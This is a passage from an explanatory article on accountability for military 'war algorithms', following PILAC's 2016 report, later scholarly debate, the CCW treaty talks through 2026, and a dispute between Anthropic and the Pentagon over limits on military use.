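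These difficulties may lead a court to blame the wrong person. PILAC cites the researcher M.C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" in work with Tim Hwang. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human in a complex automated system may absorb the blame when the whole system fails. Elish attributes this to control having spread among many people and machines while people still think of responsibility as belonging to an individual. Bo draws on Elish's later work on aviation, where responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. In the airliner case, the blame would fall on the operator on duty, who had only a few seconds to respond and was relying on a misleading screen.

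International criminal law has centred on individuals since the Nuremberg tribunal held that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". PILAC quotes the passage and questions how well this model will fit systems that learn and have distributed control. It concedes that the problem is not entirely new, since armed forces have long used distributed systems.

### Four judgments in the law of war

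Some rules of IHL require an evaluation as well as the recognition of an object. PILAC lists four evaluations that it was unclear, in 2016, whether war algorithms would be able to make, drawing partly on a Swiss paper for the CCW:

- **Civilian status in case of doubt.** Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. A similar presumption protects objects such as homes and schools.
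- **Excessive harm.** This is the weighing that the proportionality rule requires before an attack.
- **Betrayal of confidence.** The ban on perfidy forbids, for example, pretending to surrender in order to kill an enemy who trusts that the law protects the person surrendering.
- **Imperative necessity.** A party may destroy civilian property only where the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it.

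For the first judgment, the battery's classifier might give a 90 per cent probability that the aircraft is a bomber, but IHL does not say what probability removes doubt. If engineers set a threshold, someone must defend that number as a legal judgment. The presumption itself is not fully settled, as Bo and colleagues report that some states do not accept it as customary law. The second judgment is harder to reduce to a number because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

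One reason for doubt here is technical, and better AI could remove it by matching the judgments of good officers more often. The other is the legal objection Norway's delegation raised in 2016, that many of the rules presume human judgment. Bo endorses the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock's similar view that it is a mistake to equate an algorithm's output with that judgment.

The legal objection does not rule out all use of algorithms, because people can make some of the judgments in advance. A commander could judge that no civilian aircraft will enter a closed zone during the next hour and activate the battery only for that hour. According to Bo and colleagues, the open question is how far ahead a commander can make such an assessment and still reasonably foresee the effects. Activating the battery for an hour over a closed zone is easier to defend than activating it for a month over a busy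 air route.

### Is the existing law enough?

PILAC concludes that existing law covers many, though perhaps not all, of the concerns about autonomous weapons, but that states and individuals are rarely held responsible in practice. State and individual responsibility therefore seem insufficient, even together, at least until people understand the problem better. Lewis told PHAP that these traditional routes can lead, for example, to war reparations and prosecutions for war crimes.

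Bo wrote in 2025 that no court had heard a prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system. This fits PILAC's finding, but it does not show that AI caused the lack of prosecutions, because prosecutions over unlawful attacks are rare whatever the weapon. Bo attributes this partly to a lack of political will and partly to the law, which mainly criminalises intended harm.

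The first half of PILAC's verdict needs more qualification. Bo and colleagues agree that both kinds of responsibility apply, but they find that states have not settled what IHL requires of the people who develop and use autonomous weapons. Two governments may disagree about whether A broke a rule even when the rule plainly covers the airliner. Better enforcement would not solve this, because even a willing court would have no agreed standard of care to apply. Bo and colleagues recommend that states decide who must do what, when and where, and what knowledge and care to require of each person. Their study is not a fully independent check on PILAC, because Lewis took part in the study's expert discussions and commented on its text.

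In a 2023 article, Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, disputed that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. He argued that an accountability gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime, nor does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do, and so to cause fewer deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible.

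In her 2025 reply, Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She suspects that armed forces use the word "mistake" to conceal failures in how they select targets. With several layers of staff, each person can blame someone else. The commander can say they relied on the intelligence, and the analyst can say they felt pressure to estimate low casualties.

Bo also objects to treating humans and machines as alternatives, because armies mostly combine them. Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source told +972 Magazine that staff usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If such a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the error was human or mechanical. She adds that nobody can make Heller's comparison properly without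 statistics on human error in targeting, which are lacking.

Without statistics, Heller cannot show that autonomous weapons will shrink the gap, and Bo cannot show that they will widen it. Heller is right that someone choosing between two ways of fighting should compare them with each other and not with perfection. But error rates alone do not settle the comparison, because AI may also increase the number of attacks. In a hypothetical case, human crews misidentify 2 targets in every 100 and a machine misidentifies 1. If the machine also allows an army to attack 400 targets instead of 100, the number of mistaken attacks rises from 2 to 4. Bo's concern about the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting points to the same possibility.

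Bo expects criminal law to punish failures to supervise more often, and to move from requiring intent towards asking what risks the accused knew about or could foresee. That would make it possible to prosecute the commander who ignored repeated false alarms. It could also put the operator on duty back in the moral crumple zone, since failing to supervise is easiest to prove against the person at the screen. To avoid this, a court would have to ask whether the operator had enough time and information to intervene, and who decided how much of each to provide.

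## Wider oversight, the recommendations and the reception

### Scrutiny governance

Because states and individuals rarely face legal consequences, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh add a third form of accountability, which they call scrutiny governance. The term covers monitoring, review and regulation, from inside or outside an organisation, of anyone who designs, develops or uses a war algorithm. This scrutiny can begin without proof that anyone broke the law, although its findings may later support a legal claim.

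PILAC adapted its three-part scheme from a committee of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, that had studied the accountability of international organisations such as the United Nations. The committee's final report in 2004 set out three levels: scrutiny, responsibility for breaches of the law, and liability for harm caused without a breach. PILAC replaced the last of these with individual criminal responsibility. Liability without a breach would be useful in the earlier example of an air-defence battery that shoots down an airliner because of a rare fault, after the army has made every feasible check. Lawyers dispute whether the army's state broke the law in such a case, and this kind of liability would let the families receive compensation even if it did not. Space law already has such a rule. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space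 object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault.

PILAC lists five forms of scrutiny governance: independent monitoring, the development of norms, non-binding resolutions and codes of conduct, "normative design" of technical systems, and self-regulation by the technical community. Many of the clearest examples of these forms came after 2016.

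A commentator in Responsible Statecraft argues for independent monitoring, including outside investigations of incidents and disclosure about the algorithms involved. The commentator says AI targeting can leave commanders, lawyers and courts unable to learn why a strike took place. Investigators would still need the army's cooperation, because even a perfect log of the battery's decisions is no use to them if they aren't allowed to read it. Lewis (2022), in *On 'Responsible AI' in War*, warns of a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a technology that is already hard to understand.

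The development of norms overlaps with formal law because a successful proposal may become a treaty. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over autonomous weapons' "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets (Lewis 2020, *Moscow Journal of International Law*).

Non-binding texts are easier to agree on, partly because they can leave the hard questions open. One of the principles that the CCW's experts adopted in 2019 calls for accountability, in accordance with international law, for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon, but it does not specify who must account to whom. Expert bodies also try to influence governments without binding them. The Netherlands launched a global commission on responsible military AI at a summit in The Hague in 2023. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2025), which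 runs the commission's secretariat, published policy recommendations by the commission's experts.

Normative design means building legal or ethical requirements into the technology. PILAC's main example is making algorithms as auditable as possible. For the air-defence battery, that could mean a complete automatic log, which would help investigators after the shooting. Engineers could also code a legal duty into the system, for instance by blocking fire at any aircraft that matches a filed civil flight plan. This might prevent the shooting, but only if the airliner keeps to its filed route. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* sets out a framework for building IHL duties into such machines, leaving out political and ethical considerations to keep the framework general.

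Self-regulation by technologists can have quick effects, but those effects may not last. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the pledge in 2025.

### What the authors recommend

PILAC tentatively advises people who want accountability for war algorithms to combine formal and informal routes, which "at least for now" "might be" the most immediate way to regulate them. States could make and enforce their own rules of conduct for war algorithms, within and beyond their territories. Less formally, engineers could code law into technical systems and technologists could regulate themselves. PILAC's conclusion does not rank these options, assign them to particular institutions or draft a rule.

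One of the two factors is weak enforcement. In December 2015, at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, states failed to agree on a new forum on compliance with IHL. PILAC grants that this failure can be interpreted in several ways, but thinks it shows at least a lack of political will to "cast more light" on compliance.

The example also counts against the advice. The proposed forum was a voluntary meeting, not a court. States would have reported on their own compliance and discussed common problems, which is close to what PILAC means by scrutiny governance. If governments would not accept even that, they may be no more willing to admit independent monitors than to face judges. The most promising informal routes are probably those that need less government consent, such as a supplier's design choices or pressure from engineers.

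Learning systems with distributed control also fit poorly with a criminal law built around individual guilt. The case for informal tools is stronger here, because an auditor can examine the whole system, including the training data, the screen and the crew's instructions, without choosing one person to blame.

PILAC takes no side on whether to ban autonomous weapons. It asks for a "non-ideological commitment to a genuine and inclusive inquiry" and considers accountability impossible without competence in both technology and law, along with ethical, political and economic awareness. A lawyer who does not know that a classifier can change after testing, for example, will not ask which version was running during an attack, and an engineer who does not know about the duty to take precautions may not think to record whether anyone checked the flight plans.

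The authors expect social pressure to remain a vital way of changing government policy, at least where governments respond to it. But they caution that some of the many initiatives applying this pressure are better informed than others, and that many have ideological or commercial motives that could strengthen accountability or thwart it. They add that some may have considerable influence despite their shortcomings, because there is so little formal regulation. A company might, for example, promote an audit standard that its own product already meets.

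### Anderson's review and other reactions

The fullest published response was Kenneth Anderson's *Lawfare* review of 10 October 2016. Anderson called the work "an important, original intervention" and among the most interesting he had read on weapons autonomy in the previous couple of years. He thought it read like a book, and a better one than many that academic presses sent him for review. He also thought it could be useful outside war, in debates about complex, opaque software that controls dangerous physical objects.

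He mentioned two possible disagreements but put off any detailed critique. He suspected that his views on the law of war might lead him to different legal conclusions, but thought this unsurprising and not very interesting. He was broadly sympathetic to the approach to accountability, but thought he probably disagreed about the concepts of accountability and how the authors used them "to bridge the human-machine gap". He also hoped that the authors would explain their ideas on *Lawfare*, where they had already published a summary four weeks earlier.

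On 1 November 2016 Lewis and Modirzadeh presented the report at PHAP's *Expert Briefing*, an online event for legal experts and for aid workers who need advanced legal knowledge. The recommended resources included university courses on algorithms and machine learning, in keeping with the authors' call for technical competence. Lewis had told PHAP beforehand that he hoped the report would give people a useful frame for taking "concrete steps to address accountability". Blum and colleagues say they also sought criticism before publication, when one of them discussed the initial analysis with academics in China.

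Scholars do not seem to have widely adopted the concept of a war algorithm. Few later works apply or criticise the definition directly, and most of the legal literature has kept to the terms "autonomous weapons" and, more recently, "decision-support systems". In 2017 Lewis and colleagues wrote that the concept was "apparently gaining steam", citing a series called "The War Algorithm" on the website Breaking Defense, though the series may have used only the phrase and not the concept.

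### How the authors developed the idea

In that 2017 essay, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum applied the concept to the Pentagon's new Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The team's first assignment was to reduce the work of analysing drone video from Iraq and Syria. In three 90-day phases, it would label data and develop or acquire algorithms, then identify the computing resources it needed, and finally integrate the technology with existing intelligence projects.

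The authors show how this plan could affect who is killed, even though nothing in it fires a weapon. A label on a figure in a video may influence whether analysts regard that person as a combatant, a civilian, a medic or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, and the law allows soldiers to attack only some of these people. Human analysts also find such judgments hard, but armed forces can train people beforehand and hold them accountable afterwards. The authors thought it unclear what "training" or "accountability" would mean for an algorithm.

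The essay also expresses less confidence in existing law. In 2016 the authors had stressed that IHL and international criminal law already address many of the concerns. A year later they wrote that the relevant legal doctrines were in key respects "neither exhaustive nor necessarily directly applicable", at least not yet. For example, the doctrines do not translate easily into rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force.

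In 2018 the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative awarded Modirzadeh and Lewis $280,000 for two years of further research. Tim Hwang, who had developed the idea of the moral crumple zone with Elish, said in *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* that the money would support research comparing how countries design and deploy war algorithms, and work on how to test and validate the technology in light of international law.

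*Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (Lewis, 2020) turned from kinds of accountability to what states, international organisations and armed groups should do. It recommends that they publicly state their positions on key legal questions, take measures concerning their own conduct, and take steps concerning the conduct of others. A government might, for instance, publish its view on whether a malfunction can violate IHL, change how it reviews its own weapons, and question an ally about a suspicious strike. Lewis considers each pathway arguably necessary but none sufficient. This advice is more practical than that of 2016 because each actor can follow it without waiting for a treaty.

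In his 2022 chapter, Lewis makes the more ambitious argument that international law presupposes that humans carry it out, so a state cannot hand that role to a machine. From this he derives preconditions for respecting the law when a state uses AI in armed conflict. The people acting for the state must understand well enough how the tool will perform in the circumstances, work out which law applies and assess the planned use before it begins. They must impose whatever limits the law requires, adjust them if conditions change, and assess afterwards whether the use was lawful. Outsiders, such as another state's lawyers or an international judge, must be able to discover that the conduct took place, attribute it to a state and judge its legality.

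In 2016 PILAC presented auditability as an unconventional supplement to legal responsibility, but Lewis later described something like it as a condition for the law to work at all. An army that fields a system nobody can examine afterwards may be unable to respect international law, even if the system never makes a mistake.

How strict this requirement is depends on what counts as sufficient understanding. Few armies could use a neural network if commanders had to be able to explain each of its outputs, but the requirement would exclude very little if they only had to know its average error rate. Lewis offers no threshold and says repeatedly that the preconditions are only "arguably" necessary. In the chapter he writes mainly of "AI-related tools and techniques" rather than war algorithms, though he keeps the wide scope of the earlier term. In one of his examples, which concerns detention,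 Israeli authorities reportedly used algorithms to filter social media for signs of planned attacks, leading to more than 200 arrests. Lewis notes that it is unclear whether the technology was AI.

### The CCW after August 2016

The authors doubted that the CCW process would get enough political support, but the parties created a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons in December 2016. The group met in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and agreed on its guiding principles in 2019. The parties then extended its work through 2021 and asked it to consider options including a binding instrument, a political declaration and clearer guidance on existing law.

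The states remained divided over whether existing law was enough. By 2022 Lewis described the debate as a "normative deadlock" and suggested that states wanting new law might have to pursue it outside the CCW. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. In its final report, in September 2026, the group left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference in November.

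Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of that conference. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states wanted a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and he also blames the United States for blocking legal rules.

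The parties settled for drawing up an instrument by consensus, without agreeing on its content or legal status. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses how little the 128 parties could agree on. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, objected that armed forces are already using the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk.

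The authors were too doubtful about support for the process, which has lasted ten years. They were right that binding rules would be hard to negotiate. Their emphasis on definitions now looks less persuasive, because the conference failed to start negotiations even after the experts had provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons. Their other explanation, that states did not know who would gain most from the technology, fits the outcome better, although Russia's motives cannot be inferred from it. The group's mandate still covers only weapons, a restriction the authors criticised.

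### A developer's limits on military use

With a treaty no closer, limits set by developers matter more. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tested such limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger the security of military systems.

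On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October the company sought a rehearing, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

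PILAC had worried that commercial interests might weaken accountability efforts. Here a company asked for limits and its government customer penalised it, which is a different obstacle to self-regulation. The appeals court's reasoning also complicates normative design. A developer that wants to enforce legal limits through its software may need some continuing influence over how the software behaves, and the majority accepted that such influence can be a security risk. If armed forces built in the limits instead, they could avoid this objection, but outsiders would have to trust them not to remove the limits secretly.
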